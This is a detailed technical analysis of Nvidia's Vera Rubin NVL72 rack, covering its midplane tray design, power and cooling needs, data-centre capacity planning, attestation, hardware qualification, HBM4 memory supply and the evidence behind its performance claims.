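In a Grace Blackwell tray, the network adapters are near the back, and cables carry their signals to the sockets at the front. Chu and colleagues call cables the major point of failure in assembling these trays. Workers have to route them through a crowded chassis, and a scratch or a damaged end can ruin the connection. Vera Rubin replaces the cables with a midplane, an upright circuit board across the middle of the tray. The two processor boards plug into one side, and the modules for networking, power and management plug into the other.

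Fast signals fade more quickly in a circuit board than in a cable, so Nvidia also had to move the network adapters to the front. The signals that now cross about half a metre of circuit board run at 64 Gb/s per lane, compared with 200 Gb/s in the old cables. The boards still need more expensive materials, but Chu and colleagues judge that faster assembly and fewer defective trays more than make up for the added expense.

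Nvidia says a tray takes about five minutes to assemble, compared with more than an hour and a half for Blackwell. The figure of "up to 18x faster assembly and servicing" evidently comes from dividing 90 minutes by five. At CES, Huang gave the old time as two hours, which would make the factor 24. Hashrate Index, a weaker source, lists about two hours for a full rack instead of two days.

These times cover only assembly. For a repair, a technician also has to find the fault, take the tray out of service and test it afterwards, and the midplane does little to shorten those steps. Nvidia's technical article is inconsistent about whether work can continue during a repair. In it, Nvidia lists compute trays among the parts that technicians can replace without interrupting active workloads, but also says that a compute tray must go offline for maintenance. In its June datasheet, Nvidia claims replacement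 without interruption only for switch trays. An operator will probably lose four GPUs while a compute tray is under repair, and keep running at reduced bandwidth while a switch tray is out.

Kress's claim of better serviceability is therefore supported by a sensible design and one comparison of assembly times, and her claim of better resilience only by the design. The trays have no fans and fewer fragile connections, technicians can replace the CPU memory modules, and the GPUs test themselves when idle. But Nvidia gives no failure rates for either generation in the technical article or the datasheet. "Cable-free" describes only the trays. The rack has as many copper cables behind them as its predecessor, and Chu and colleagues say such cables caused reliability problems in the Blackwell generation.

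The design leaves server makers and cloud companies less to customise. They can still use their own power, management and BlueField modules, as long as these fit Nvidia's connectors and dimensions. Dotson reported that in October Nvidia contributed key rack and tray designs to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, so that more companies can make compatible parts.

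### Supplying the power

NVIDIA gives 227 kW as the approved maximum for a rack, and Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* uses the same number. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* page lists up to 240 kW. A Grace Blackwell rack needs 120 to 140 kW, according to Chu and colleagues.

Most of this power goes to the 72 GPUs, which use 166 kW at 2,300 W each. Operators can choose 1,800 W, which Nvidia calls Max-Q, or any other limit up to the maximum. Chu and colleagues say that going from Max-Q to the maximum setting, Max-P, raises the rack's power by 20% but its performance by much less. By that ratio, a rack at Max-Q needs about 190 kW.

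Electricity reaches the rack as three-phase alternating current at 415 to 480 volts. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes a reference design for NVL72 sites that uses 480 volts. Inside the rack, four power shelves of 110 kW each convert it to direct current at 50 volts. Three shelves are enough for 227 kW, so the rack can keep running if one fails. The current then flows to the trays through a busbar, a thick metal conductor:

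227,000 W ÷ 50 V = 4,540 A

The busbar is rated for more than 5,000 amperes, compared with 2,900 for Grace Blackwell. It needs liquid cooling because the rack has no fans to remove its heat.

Vera Rubin takes 50 volts all the way to the processor board to reduce the power lost in conductors, whereas Grace Blackwell steps the voltage down to 12 volts earlier. This loss rises with the square of the current. A processor board draws about 4,800 W, which is 96 amperes at 50 volts or 400 amperes at 12 volts, so the loss at 12 volts would be about 17 times as great.

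The site also has to handle sudden changes in power demand. During training, thousands of GPUs calculate together, then all pause to exchange data, so a large site's power draw can swing by megawatts. Capacitors in the rack absorb some of these swings and, according to Nvidia, store about six times as much energy as those in a GB300 rack. Nvidia had earlier advertised 20 times more storage, presumably compared with an older rack.

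### Cooling water

Grace Blackwell compute trays use liquid for about 85% of their cooling and air for the rest. Vera Rubin uses only liquid. Coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to a coolant distribution unit, which transfers the heat to a separate water loop in the building.

The coolant can enter the rack at up to 45°C. In most climates, outside air can cool water to that temperature, so operators may need chillers (refrigeration machines) only on hot days or as a backup. Blackwell can already run on water above 40°C, although Nvidia presented the 45°C limit as an advance. Chu and colleagues report that most operators still design for 20 to 30°C.

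Warm coolant has a cost because it can absorb less heat before it gets too hot. Chu and colleagues put the maximum temperature on leaving the rack at about 65°C, which leaves a rise of 20°C. Water absorbs 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram for each degree, so a rack at full power needs:

227 kW ÷ (4.2 × 20) = 2.7 kg per second, or about 160 litres a minute

With coolant entering at 25°C, the rise could be 40°C and half that flow would be enough. Operators who want to save on chillers therefore need larger pumps and pipes, and may also need more distribution units. In September, Supermicro began shipping racks along with a 1.8 MW distribution unit, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026). A unit of that size can cool seven racks at full power, while Chu and colleagues say one unit now typically serves about ten GB200 racks.

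### Floor load and network links

A complete rack weighs about 1.8 tonnes and is fragile enough to need special transport, according to ServerNews' *Фото дня* (2026), a report on an August delivery to Microsoft. Assuming a common footprint of 0.6 by 1.2 metres, the load is 2.5 tonnes per square metre. The operator has to check the whole route from the loading dock as well as the final position.

Each GPU has two 800 Gb/s links to the outside network, so a rack has 144 links, more than the 128 ports a single Spectrum-6 chip has at that speed. Larger sites need several layers of switches. Chu and colleagues give the maximum number of GPUs as 2 × (k ÷ 2)^L, where k is the number of ports on a switch and L is the number of layers. Two layers of 144-port switches can connect 10,368 GPUs, and two layers of 512-port switches 131,072. These figures assume that each GPU's two links go to separate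 networks, so the operator has to build the whole set of switches twice.

### Which Blackwell sites can be reused

Vera Rubin racks fit the floor plan of an existing liquid-cooled data center more easily than its power and cooling. Nvidia kept the rack size and the 45°C limit, and says the design "drops seamlessly into existing liquid-cooled data centers". But a row of ten Grace Blackwell racks at 130 kW each has 1.3 MW available, enough for five Vera Rubin racks at full power or six at Max-Q. To refill all ten positions, the operator would need almost 1 MW more, along with matching electrical feeds and coolant flow.

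The best sites for Vera Rubin are therefore those that already run full Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks and either have spare power or have owners who will accept empty rack positions. Sites that supply colder water can keep doing so. Sites that chose Nvidia's lower-density version of the GB200, which spread 72 GPUs over two racks, have a harder task because Vera Rubin has no equivalent.

A building with only air cooling needs new plumbing or a sidecar, a cabinet that uses air to cool the servers' liquid coolant. Supermicro offers sidecars for both the NVL72 and its eight-GPU NVL8 servers. An operator who starts with a single NVL8 does not need 227 kW in one place, but a rack of nine has as many GPUs as an NVL72.

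### How many racks fit in 100 megawatts

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. NVIDIA gives 1.1 for Vera Rubin sites and 1.25 for Blackwell. At 1.1, a 100 MW site has 90.9 MW left after cooling and electrical losses. Network switches and storage outside the racks need power too, and 10% is a reasonable allowance, in line with the share for networking that Chu and colleagues' estimates imply. That leaves 81.8 MW for the racks:

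81,800 kW ÷ 227 kW = 360 racks, or 25,920 GPUs

This result is somewhat optimistic, because a PUE of 1.1 may hold on average but not on the hottest afternoon, when the chillers run. In its breakdown of a 100 MW site, NVIDIA sets aside 20 MW for facility overhead, which would reduce the number of racks to 317. Supermicro plans 16 racks for every 5 MW, or 320 for the site.

### The claim of 40% more racks

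The calculation reserves 227 kW for every rack, but racks rarely all need their maximum at once. Nvidia sells a set of technologies called MaxLPS to use the spare power. Its software measures the power each rack draws, reassigns what is unused and limits the GPUs so that the racks together stay within their power budget. Nvidia projects that MaxLPS and better planning will allow up to 40% more Rubin GPUs on the same power. Its earlier figure was 30%.

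| Basis for a 100 MW site | Racks | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro's plan | 320 | 23,040 |
| Calculation above | 360 | 25,920 |
| Calculation above plus 40% | 504 | 36,288 |
| Nvidia's product page, with MaxLPS | about 556 | 40,000 |

Nvidia advertises 40,000 GPUs for 100 MW. The calculation gives about that number with a PUE of 1.1, a 40% increase and no allowance for outside networking and storage, so a buyer should treat 40,000 as an upper limit.

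The operator gives up running every rack at full power at once. If all 504 racks needed 227 kW at the same time, they would draw 114 MW, but the site has only 81.8 MW for them, so the software would have to hold them to an average of 162 kW each. Performance would fall, but by less than power, since the last few hundred watts per GPU add little speed.

Whether this matters depends on whether the racks run inference or training. Inference demand varies from moment to moment, and the GPUs often wait on memory, so many racks have power to spare. Training keeps most GPUs busy at the same time. NVIDIA acknowledges that sites that mainly train models may have to start with fewer racks and add the rest when they turn to inference. These sites would still have to pay upfront for the space, cooling and network for all the racks.

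The evidence so far comes from inference workloads. Running DeepSeek-R1, Nvidia cut the power reserved for a Vera Rubin rack from 136 to 101 kW without reducing throughput, which would make room for 35% more racks. But the initial 136 kW was already far below 227 kW, so the test used a fairly light load. Ian Buck repeated the 40% figure in a talk that appears in Chinese in Andy730's *英伟达副总裁Ian Buck：从 Vera Rubin 平台看 Agentic AI 时代的算力演进*, but Nvidia writes in its MaxLPS overview that testing on Vera Rubin "remains in progress".

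The control software is also unfinished. NVIDIA offers it as a developer preview and advises against using it in production outside authorised collaborations. NVIDIA suggests a trial that compares four Grace Blackwell racks with three on the same power. An operator who installs 40% more racks depends on this software to stay within the site's limits, and therefore still needs independent circuit protection.

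### The other racks in the range

Nvidia sells four other types of rack to work with the NVL72, including one with 256 Vera CPUs for AI agents. Buck said in his talk that customers had been running agents' tools on the CPUs attached to Blackwell GPUs and now needed dedicated CPUs. The BlueField-4 STX rack stores the KV caches of long conversations on flash drives, and the Spectrum-6 SPX rack holds Ethernet switches.

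Nvidia added the Groq 3 LPX rack to the range in March 2026, after its $20 billion acquisition of the chip company Groq. The rack holds 256 Groq 3 chips, which take over token generation from the Rubin GPUs. Tom's Hardware puts the chips' combined memory at about 128 GB, less than half that of one Rubin GPU. A large model therefore needs several of these racks or must stay partly on the GPUs.

*NVIDIA puts Vera Rubin into production for AI inference* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in August that the combination of NVL72 and LPX was in full production. Nvidia said the combination had generated 3,400 tokens per second in a benchmark with very long prompts, running Gemma 4 31B, a model small enough to fit easily in one LPX rack.

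Nvidia's largest standard arrangement, the POD, has 40 racks, of which only 16 are NVL72s. The 10% allowance in the 100 MW example covers switches and storage but not Groq or CPU racks, so a site that adds those will have power for fewer NVL72s.

### What encryption and attestation can prove

A company that rents a rack normally has to trust the cloud provider, whose staff control the machine and could in principle read its memory. Confidential computing reduces the need for that trust by encrypting data and isolating it from the provider's software. Nvidia introduced it for GPUs two generations ago, but the Grace CPU did not support it. The Vera CPU does, and Nvidia says the protection now covers all the CPUs and GPUs in the rack and the connections between them.

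Attestation lets the tenant check that the protection is in place. The hardware measures its firmware, drivers and running software and produces a cryptographic report, which the tenant compares with Nvidia's reference values before sending any data or decryption keys. A match is strong evidence that the chips are genuine and that the measured software is the expected version. Tenants in regulated industries can also keep the report for auditors.

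Attestation can reveal a change to the measured software but cannot prevent one, so Nvidia overstated its protection in May when it said attestation would "ensure the system is tamper-proof". Attestation also does not show that the approved software is free of security flaws, or stop the provider from switching the rack off. The tenant still has to trust Nvidia, which designs the chips, supplies the reference values and usually runs the service that checks the reports. Nvidia does support sites cut off from outside networks, where the check cannot depend on a live connection to that service.

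## How samples are qualified and what can fail

CoreWeave announced a working Vera Rubin rack on 1 June 2026. Four months later, on 1 October, Patrizio (2026) reported in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* that customers could use the platform in CoreWeave's cloud. Switching on a rack takes very little of that time. *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (Roach, 2026) reports that a rack at Nvidia's own test lab went from truck to power-on in 47 minutes. CoreWeave presumably spent part of the four months waiting for production hardware and much of the rest on qualification.

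### From first power to approval

Companies rarely publish the results a system needs to pass, so the table follows general practice in the server industry. The steps overlap, and engineers repeat many of them whenever the hardware or firmware changes.

| Step | Who mainly does it | How a failure shows | Cost of finding it late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powering up | Nvidia for chips, server makers for trays | A chip does not respond, or some of its memory is missing | A new version of the chip and months of delay |
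| Firmware | Nvidia and server makers | Parts disappear after a restart, or links run slowly | An update and restart for every installed rack |
| Electrical tests | Nvidia, memory makers and server makers | Transmission errors rise at certain voltages or temperatures | New circuit boards, or a lower speed |
| Thermal tests | Nvidia and server makers | GPUs slow down to protect themselves, or coolant leaks | New cooling parts and damaged trays |
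| Long runs under load | Server makers, then cloud companies | Crashes after hours or days | Repairs on site and idle racks |
| Software porting | Nvidia, cloud companies and AI developers | Programs crash or run far too slowly | Racks that earn little while engineers fix the code |
| Numerical checks | Nvidia and AI developers | Wrong results without an error message | Weeks of training to repeat |
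| Fault and repair tests | Cloud companies and server makers | One fault stops other racks, or a new tray does not rejoin | Longer outages for as long as the rack is in use |
| Rack tests | Server makers, then cloud companies after delivery | GPUs work singly but not together | Rebuilding or returning a rack of 1.8 tonnes |
| Multi-rack tests | Cloud companies and Nvidia | Jobs stall as more racks join | A late opening for the whole cluster |

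When engineers first power up a new board, they limit the current and switch on one supply voltage at a time so that a short circuit does not destroy it. The chip then loads its firmware, built-in software that starts the hardware and sets its voltages and link speeds. Gayton (2026) reports in *Dell and CoreWeave focus on AI infrastructure reliability* that the two companies work through firmware settings and mechanical changes before the first rack exists. Dell also improves its factory tests using what CoreWeave learns from running racks. Sarat Krishnan, a Dell engineering director, called this "pushing your risk to the left", or earlier in the schedule, because late faults cost more.

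Engineers use electrical tests to find marginal links, which only just work. When the first samples shipped, Nvidia's target for NVLink was 3.6 TB/s per GPU, or 28.8 trillion bits per second. If one bit in a thousand trillion arrived wrong at that speed, each GPU's links would have an error about every 35 seconds, and the whole rack would have about two a second. Hardware can correct or resend bad data, so a few errors do no harm, but a marginal link wastes time and may eventually shut down. Engineers count the errors while varying voltage and temperature, because a link that is reliable with cool water may be unreliable with water at 45°C.

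For thermal tests, they run the GPUs at full power with the warmest coolant the specification allows, and repeatedly heat and cool the hardware. The chips, package and board expand by different amounts, which can bend the package or crack its joints. Chu and colleagues describe several changes to the Rubin package that address this kind of wear, including a stiffener against warping and a gold coating that protects the lid from the liquid metal under the cold plate. Corrosion takes a long time to show, so a customer with a sample for a few weeks would probably not see it.

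Rare faults are the reason for long runs under load. Suppose that a buyer will tolerate one stoppage per rack every 30 days, and that stoppages occur at random. To be 95% confident that the design is at least that reliable, the testers need about 90 days of running time without a single stoppage:

−ln(0.05) × 30 days ≈ 90 days

Showing that a design is reliable takes many more samples than showing that it works. A 48-hour test of one rack has a 94% chance of missing a fault that occurs once a month. One rack would take three months to accumulate the required running time, while eight racks would take 11 days.

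Software porting has been easier for Rubin than it was for Blackwell. GPU programs consist largely of kernels, short routines for operations such as matrix multiplication. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) explains that engineers had to rewrite Hopper's kernels because they did not run on Blackwell at all, whereas Rubin can run Blackwell's. Developers still have to tune or rewrite kernels to get the highest speed, but they can start with working code. Delay at this stage is expensive because the hardware is already in place. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball estimate that a Rubin GPU costs its owner $3.57 an hour. At that rate, a rack costs about $6,200 a day, even when idle. A hundred racks waiting a week for a software fix would cost about $4.3 million, less any electricity saved.

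Numerical checks are difficult because two correct computers can give different answers. For example, suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000, it rounds away each 4 and gets 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. GPUs that share a sum can add its parts in different orders, so testers allow small differences when comparing a model's outputs on Rubin and Blackwell. To find a faulty chip, they can run the same calculation in the same order on every GPU and look for one whose result differs in any bit.

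A feature can also work as designed and still make a model worse. Ibarra and colleagues describe a Rubin option that discards two of every four intermediate values, including the scores that determine how much weight a model gives each earlier token. Nvidia has published no accuracy data for this option, so a developer who turns it on has to test the model's answers again.

In fault and repair tests, engineers deliberately disable a tray, interrupt the coolant or trigger a leak sensor, then check that the effects stay local and that work resumes. According to CoreWeave's technical account, the company built a valve assembly for this generation that can shut off one rack's coolant while neighbouring racks keep running, and its control software can detect a failing server and start replacing it. CoreWeave describes what the equipment should do but gives no results from fault tests.

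Multi-rack tests matter because failures add up. If each rack stops once in 30 days, a training job on 100 racks will stop about every seven hours. A slow GPU can be almost as bad as a failed one, since all the others wait for it. CoreWeave's *Why AI Factories Need Proof Before Production* cites two weeks of continuous running as an example of what real workloads demand. Nvidia's Exemplar Cloud programme compares a cloud company's cluster with Nvidia's own performance targets on real workloads. CoreWeave passed the programme's training test on 576 Blackwell GPUs, or eight racks. A test of that size is enough to exercise the network, but it would miss problems that first appear at thousands of GPUs.

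### Finished trays, tested racks and connected racks

Server makers number the stages of assembly. Level 10 (L10) is a complete, tested server, which for Vera Rubin means a compute tray. L11 is a rack with its trays, power and cooling installed and tested together. L12 is a group of networked racks tested with software. Companies draw these lines in slightly different places, so a buyer needs the list of tests as well as the level to know what was tested.

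A tray holds four of the rack's 72 GPUs, so an L10 test cannot show whether the copper connections at the back of the rack carry traffic among all of them. The L11 test also matters because a rack has so many parts. NVIDIA's *How Dell Technologies Is Building the Engines of AI Factories* puts the GB200 NVL72 at 1.2 million parts. If one part in a million were faulty, the average rack would contain more than one faulty part.

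In February, *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers* repeated a market rumour that Nvidia would supply finished L10 trays, leaving server makers to start at L11. *NVIDIA Moves AI Server Designs to In-House for Full Vertical Integrations* (2025), a post on a personal website, lists their remaining work as rack assembly, power configuration and cooling. It is a poor source that seems to describe a rack as a tray, since it includes 110 kW of power equipment in the tray. Chu and colleagues provide better evidence that Nvidia has tightened its control of the design, but Nvidia could do that without building every tray itself.

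Labour savings are a weak argument for finished trays. At 1,000 racks a month, factories need 18,000 compute trays. If one person took two hours over each, the time Huang gave for Blackwell, the work would occupy about 225 people full time. At five minutes a tray it would occupy nine or ten. That is a large reduction, but 215 wages are trivial beside the value of 72,000 GPUs. NVIDIA has since lowered its assembly time to one minute, which would change the total very little. (It also says that the tray has no cables, while Tom's Hardware counted two.)

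Quality and testing are better arguments for a common tray. If five server makers each design their own, each has to repeat the electrical and thermal tests, and finding a fault in one design may not help the other makers. With one tray, Nvidia can test it once, correct a fault for everybody and supply the same spare part everywhere. But a flaw in the common tray would affect every maker at once, and a buyer could not avoid it by switching to another server maker.

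Server makers would also lose much of what distinguishes their products. They could still compete on price, delivery, repairs and fitting racks to particular buildings, which is not trivial. Krishnan told Gayton that some data centres bring coolant in from above and others from below, and that their power cables vary in size. The speed is probably worth the loss of choice for a buyer who wants racks in the first year, but a server maker that used to earn its margin from board design has much less reason to like the arrangement.

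### The first racks at customers

Microsoft was the first customer to report a running rack. According to Converge Digest, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote on X that Microsoft was the first cloud company to bring up an NVL72 for validation. MEXC's *Microsoft (MSFT) Leads Cloud Race as First to Validate Nvidia’s Vera Rubin* (2026) dates the post to a Friday, which was 13 March, at most 18 days after Nvidia shipped its first samples. Kress did not say in February whether the samples were chips, trays or racks, but Microsoft's post makes it likely that complete racks were among them or followed almost immediately.

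CoreWeave (2026) made a stronger claim on 1 June, calling itself the first AI cloud provider with a "fully validated and operational" NVL72, which Dell supplied. This is compatible with Microsoft's claim if Microsoft had begun validation in March and CoreWeave was the first to announce that it had finished. CoreWeave also said it was the first AI cloud provider to bring up the platform, which is true only if Microsoft does not count as an AI cloud provider.

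"Fully validated" also meant less than it suggests. In SiliconANGLE's *Powering AI agents* (2026), part of coverage that CoreWeave sponsored, product director Harshdeep Banwait describes checking that the Vera CPUs, Rubin GPUs and network chips worked together as a system, which is a rack test. Ibarra and colleagues report that the performance figures CoreWeave published in July came from a Dell engineering sample with no network between racks. If this was the rack from the June announcement, CoreWeave had validated a pre-production machine and had not yet done any multi-rack tests on it.

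Other companies followed during the summer and autumn:

- Oracle received one of the first systems for validation by June, according to Mujtaba, in *The World’s Top Cloud Providers Are Now Getting NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin NVL72*.
- Google Cloud had a system running by 21 July for Ineffable Intelligence, a London AI company, which was using it to test its infrastructure.
- Nebius, another cloud company, had received its first rack in Finland by late July.
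- Nscale, a British data-centre company, switched on its first servers in November, as Telecompaper's *Nscale marks launch of first servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system* reported.

The Google system is the most informative of these, because an outside developer was using it for its own work. Roach also saw a rack running OpenAI workloads in July, but that rack was in Nvidia's lab, where its engineers could fix any problems.

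### HBM4 as a worked case

The memory on the Rubin GPU had to pass its own qualification, and more of that process became public than usual. An HBM4 stack for Rubin has 12 layers of memory chips on top of a base chip. If each layer has a 99% chance of being attached correctly, 89% of 12-layer stacks will be good, compared with 92% of eight-layer stacks.

The memory maker tests the finished stack, but the stack then has to work in the same package as a very hot GPU, where it is hard to replace. If 1% of the stacks that passed the first test fail after mounting, nearly 8% of GPUs will have at least one bad stack out of eight. Each of those failures could waste two large compute dies and seven good stacks, or force Nvidia to sell the GPU with less memory.

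Nvidia made the test harder by asking for about 10.8 Gb/s per pin, according to Chu and colleagues, well above the industry standard of 8 Gb/s. A stack that runs at 9.5 Gb/s meets the standard but misses Nvidia's original target. The lower bandwidth Nvidia published in October needs only about 9.4 Gb/s, so more of the suppliers' output would have been usable.

In early June, Huang told Bloomberg that all three large memory makers, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, had qualified and were in production, as 钟 (2026) reported in *英伟达黄仁勋：三星、SK 海力士、美光通过认证，有资格供应 HBM4 内存*. Chu and colleagues had written in February that Micron was effectively out of the running, with Samsung and SK hynix well ahead, but they were wrong about Micron, at least on qualification. Huang did not say how much Nvidia would buy from each company, and a supplier can qualify and still receive few orders.

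SK hynix began volume shipments of 12-layer HBM4 to Nvidia at the end of June, according to industry sources cited in Wang (2026), *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp*. The first Vera Rubin samples came four months before that, so they must have used earlier memory. Stacks shipped in late June still had to go through packaging, tray assembly and rack testing, so they could hardly have reached customers in large numbers before the autumn.

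The date for Samsung is less clear. 박 writes that Samsung announced the start of volume HBM4 sales for Vera Rubin with its first-quarter results. In mid-July, however, *Samsung has yet to receive HBM4 volume-production order from Nvidia, Dealsite reports* (Wang, 2026) relayed a Korean report that Samsung had sold Nvidia only evaluation samples. Both accounts could be right if Samsung counted samples from its production line as volume sales. Samsung's announcement therefore does not establish that it was supplying Nvidia in quantity before the summer, even though a company's statement to investors normally deserves more weight than unnamed sources.

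In August Nvidia reportedly asked Samsung and SK hynix for a larger share of eight-layer stacks. *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* (Wang, 2026) attributes the request to heat, packaging yield and scarce supply. Shorter stacks are easier to cool and build, but they hold less. A twelve-layer stack holds 36 GB, so an eight-layer stack of the same chips would hold 24 GB, and a GPU with eight of them would have 192 GB, no more than a GB200. The suppliers were aiming to begin volume shipments of the eight-layer version only in the second quarter of 2027 (Wang, *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*, 2026), so the racks that Nvidia shipped in 2026 presumably use twelve-layer stacks.

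The demand at Nvidia's December shipping rate is easy to work out:

72 GPUs × 8 stacks = 576 stacks per rack

576 stacks × 1,000 racks = 576,000 stacks a month

The 576,000 HBM4 stacks, with 12 layers each, contain 6.9 million memory chips and hold about 20.7 million GB. If a tenth of the stacks were lost in packaging and testing, suppliers would have to deliver 640,000 to fill the racks. The eight-GPU NVL8 boards and spare parts would require more. The calculation assumes that every rack in Nvidia's figure is an NVL72. Racks of Vera CPUs contain no HBM4, so demand would be lower if Nvidia included them in its count.

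### What happened with Blackwell

A chip can still run into problems after samples ship, as Blackwell did. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024 and sent customers the first samples in its second fiscal quarter, which ran from 29 April to 28 July. When it reported that quarter's results in August, it disclosed a change to the chip's mask to improve yield. A mask is a patterned plate used to print one layer of a chip, and yield is the share of chips that work.

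Huang said in October 2024 that the cause was a design flaw and that it was "100% Nvidia's fault". Nvidia could make working chips, but too few of them. A customer's tests can miss this kind of problem entirely, because the customer receives only working chips. After correcting the flaw, Nvidia shipped 13,000 sample GPUs in its third fiscal quarter, so sampling can involve thousands of GPUs.

The racks then had problems too. *The Information*, a technology news site, reported in November 2024 that racks with 72 GPUs were overheating and that Nvidia had asked suppliers to change the design several times. In January 2025 it reported overheating and faulty connections between chips in the first racks delivered, and said that large customers had cut or postponed orders. These reports relied on unnamed sources. Ibarra and colleagues also describe reliability problems with the copper connections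 at the back of the rack. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that cables and hoses in the trays had slowed production and delayed the rollout.

Nvidia nevertheless reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025. Large sales therefore began three to nine months after the first samples, depending on when in each quarter the shipments fell. Dependable supply of full racks took longer. The clearest public sign of it came on 28 May 2025, at least ten months after the first samples, when Kress said that the largest cloud companies were each installing nearly 1,000 NVL72 racks a week on average.

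Just over nine months passed between the first Vera Rubin samples and Nvidia's report of more than 1,000 racks a month, a rate Nvidia may have reached somewhat earlier. The comparison with Blackwell favours Vera Rubin only slightly, because the Blackwell figure from May 2025 is for a much higher installation rate. According to 박, Nvidia also said that it supplied customers only a month after building the first production rack. That month began after the sample tests, so a buyer planning for the next generation should allow for the nine months instead.

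## Measuring whether the performance claims hold

Nvidia advertised Vera Rubin's performance for six months before anyone published a measurement. In July 2026 CoreWeave released what it called the "first-ever measured silicon performance" of an NVL72, so the figures Nvidia gave in January must have been projections. Later figures come from real racks, but the conditions vary widely.

| Claim | Compared with | Model | Number format | Speed for each user | Basis |
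|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fourth the GPUs for training (January) | GB200 | Hypothetical mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters | Not stated | Does not apply | Projected |
| Up to 10x tokens per megawatt (January) | GB200 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Not stated | "Comparable" on both | Projected |
| 10x tokens per megawatt (July) | GB200 with 2025 software | DeepSeek R1 | NVFP4 | About 150 tokens per second | Measured by CoreWeave |
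| Up to 30x agent throughput per megawatt (August) | GB300 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Model published in a mix of 4 and 8 bits | 160 tokens per second | Measured by Nvidia |

Throughput is the total number of tokens a system produces per second for all its users. Nvidia prefers to measure throughput per megawatt of power supplied, because many sites cannot get more electricity. A tenfold gain in this measure would let such a site produce ten times as many tokens. It would not necessarily cut the cost per token tenfold, since that also depends on the price of the rack.

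In November Nvidia added a fifth figure, more than ten times the agent throughput per watt, from a new industry test called MLPerf Endpoints.

### Why one ratio is not enough

An operator can raise a system's total throughput by running larger batches, but this slows the output to each user. Each system therefore has a curve of total throughput against speed per user, and the performance ratio between two systems depends on which points on their curves are compared.

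Two hypothetical machines differ only in memory speed. Machine A reads 9,000 GB per second and machine B reads 18,000 GB. To generate one more token for every user, each machine has to read 80 GB of parameters plus 1 GB of stored conversation per user. To give each user 100 tokens per second, it must finish that read in a hundredth of a second. Machine A can read 90 GB in that time, which leaves 10 GB after the parameters, enough for 10 users. Machine B can read 180 GB, which leaves enough for 100 users.

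**Invented numbers, for illustration only**

| Tokens per second, each user | Machine A: users | Machine A: total tokens per second | Machine B: users | Machine B: total tokens per second | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 820 | 8,200 | 1,720 | 17,200 | 2.1x |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 280 | 14,000 | 2.8x |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 10x |
| 150 | 0 | Not possible | 40 | 6,000 | No ratio |

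Machine B's memory is always exactly twice as fast as machine A's, yet its maker could truthfully advertise a gain of two or ten times. The largest ratios appear just below machine A's limit of about 112 tokens per second, where machine A has almost no capacity left for users.

Real systems have the same kind of curve. In one GPU configuration described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising each user's speed about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut each GPU's throughput by a factor of about 30, from about 5,900 to 200.

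The ratio also changes with the model and the kind of work. According to NVIDIA, the throughput per megawatt of a GB300 rack is up to 40 times that of an older eight-GPU H200 server on DeepSeek R1 with fixed-length prompts, up to 15 times on DeepSeek V4 Pro with recorded agent sessions, and up to 80 times on Kimi K3 with the same kind of sessions.

A buyer therefore has to decide first how fast the answers need to be. A reasoning model takes 160 seconds to write 8,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second, and 53 seconds at 150. The difference matters for a coding agent that goes through dozens of such steps, but less for a chat service, where people cannot read nearly that fast.

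### The measurements of July 2026

CoreWeave ran DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, on a Vera Rubin rack and a GB200 rack. Ibarra and colleagues describe the test as a single exchange with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer. Both racks used four-bit numbers, Nvidia's inference software and the main techniques for speeding up inference, such as drafting several tokens at once and using separate GPUs for reading prompts and writing answers. At about 150 tokens per second for each user, Vera Rubin produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200 rack.

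The baseline is the weak point because the GB200 results dated from 2025. SemiAnalysis repeats its open-source inference tests, InferenceX, as software improves, so Ibarra and colleagues could compare CoreWeave's Rubin data with Blackwell results from July 2026.

| Tokens per second, each user | Rubin compared with GB200, 2025 software | Rubin compared with GB300, July 2026 software |
|---|---|---|
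| Up to 100 | Under 3x at the lowest speeds | About 2x |
| 150 | About 10x | Between 2x and 4x |
| 200 | About 6x | About 4x |
| 300 | GB200 cannot reach this speed | 5.4x |
| 350 | GB200 cannot reach this speed | GB300 cannot reach this speed |

The tenfold gain is real, but it applies only at 150 tokens per second and against an old baseline. Ibarra and colleagues note that this speed was about 50% faster than the "fast mode" that leading AI companies were selling at the time, which puts fast mode at around 100 tokens per second. At that speed or below, Rubin's lead over a current GB300 was only about twofold. The twofold figure is the better one for planning an ordinary chat service.

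Rubin's lead at 300 tokens per second is as large as 5.4 times mostly because the GB300 is at the very end of its range there, as machine A was in the invented example. (Ibarra and colleagues open their article by giving 5.4 times as the lead over the GB200 "today", but in their detailed comparison it is the lead over the GB300.) Rubin's ability to serve users at 350 tokens per second at all may matter more to some buyers than any of the ratios.

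Some of CoreWeave's choices probably worked against Rubin. DeepSeek R1 is fairly small by 2026 standards, and a single exchange with a short prompt makes little use of Rubin's faster memory. Rubin's software was also new. On the other hand, the rack was an engineering sample, and SemiAnalysis, which was still waiting for access to its own Rubin system, had not verified the data.

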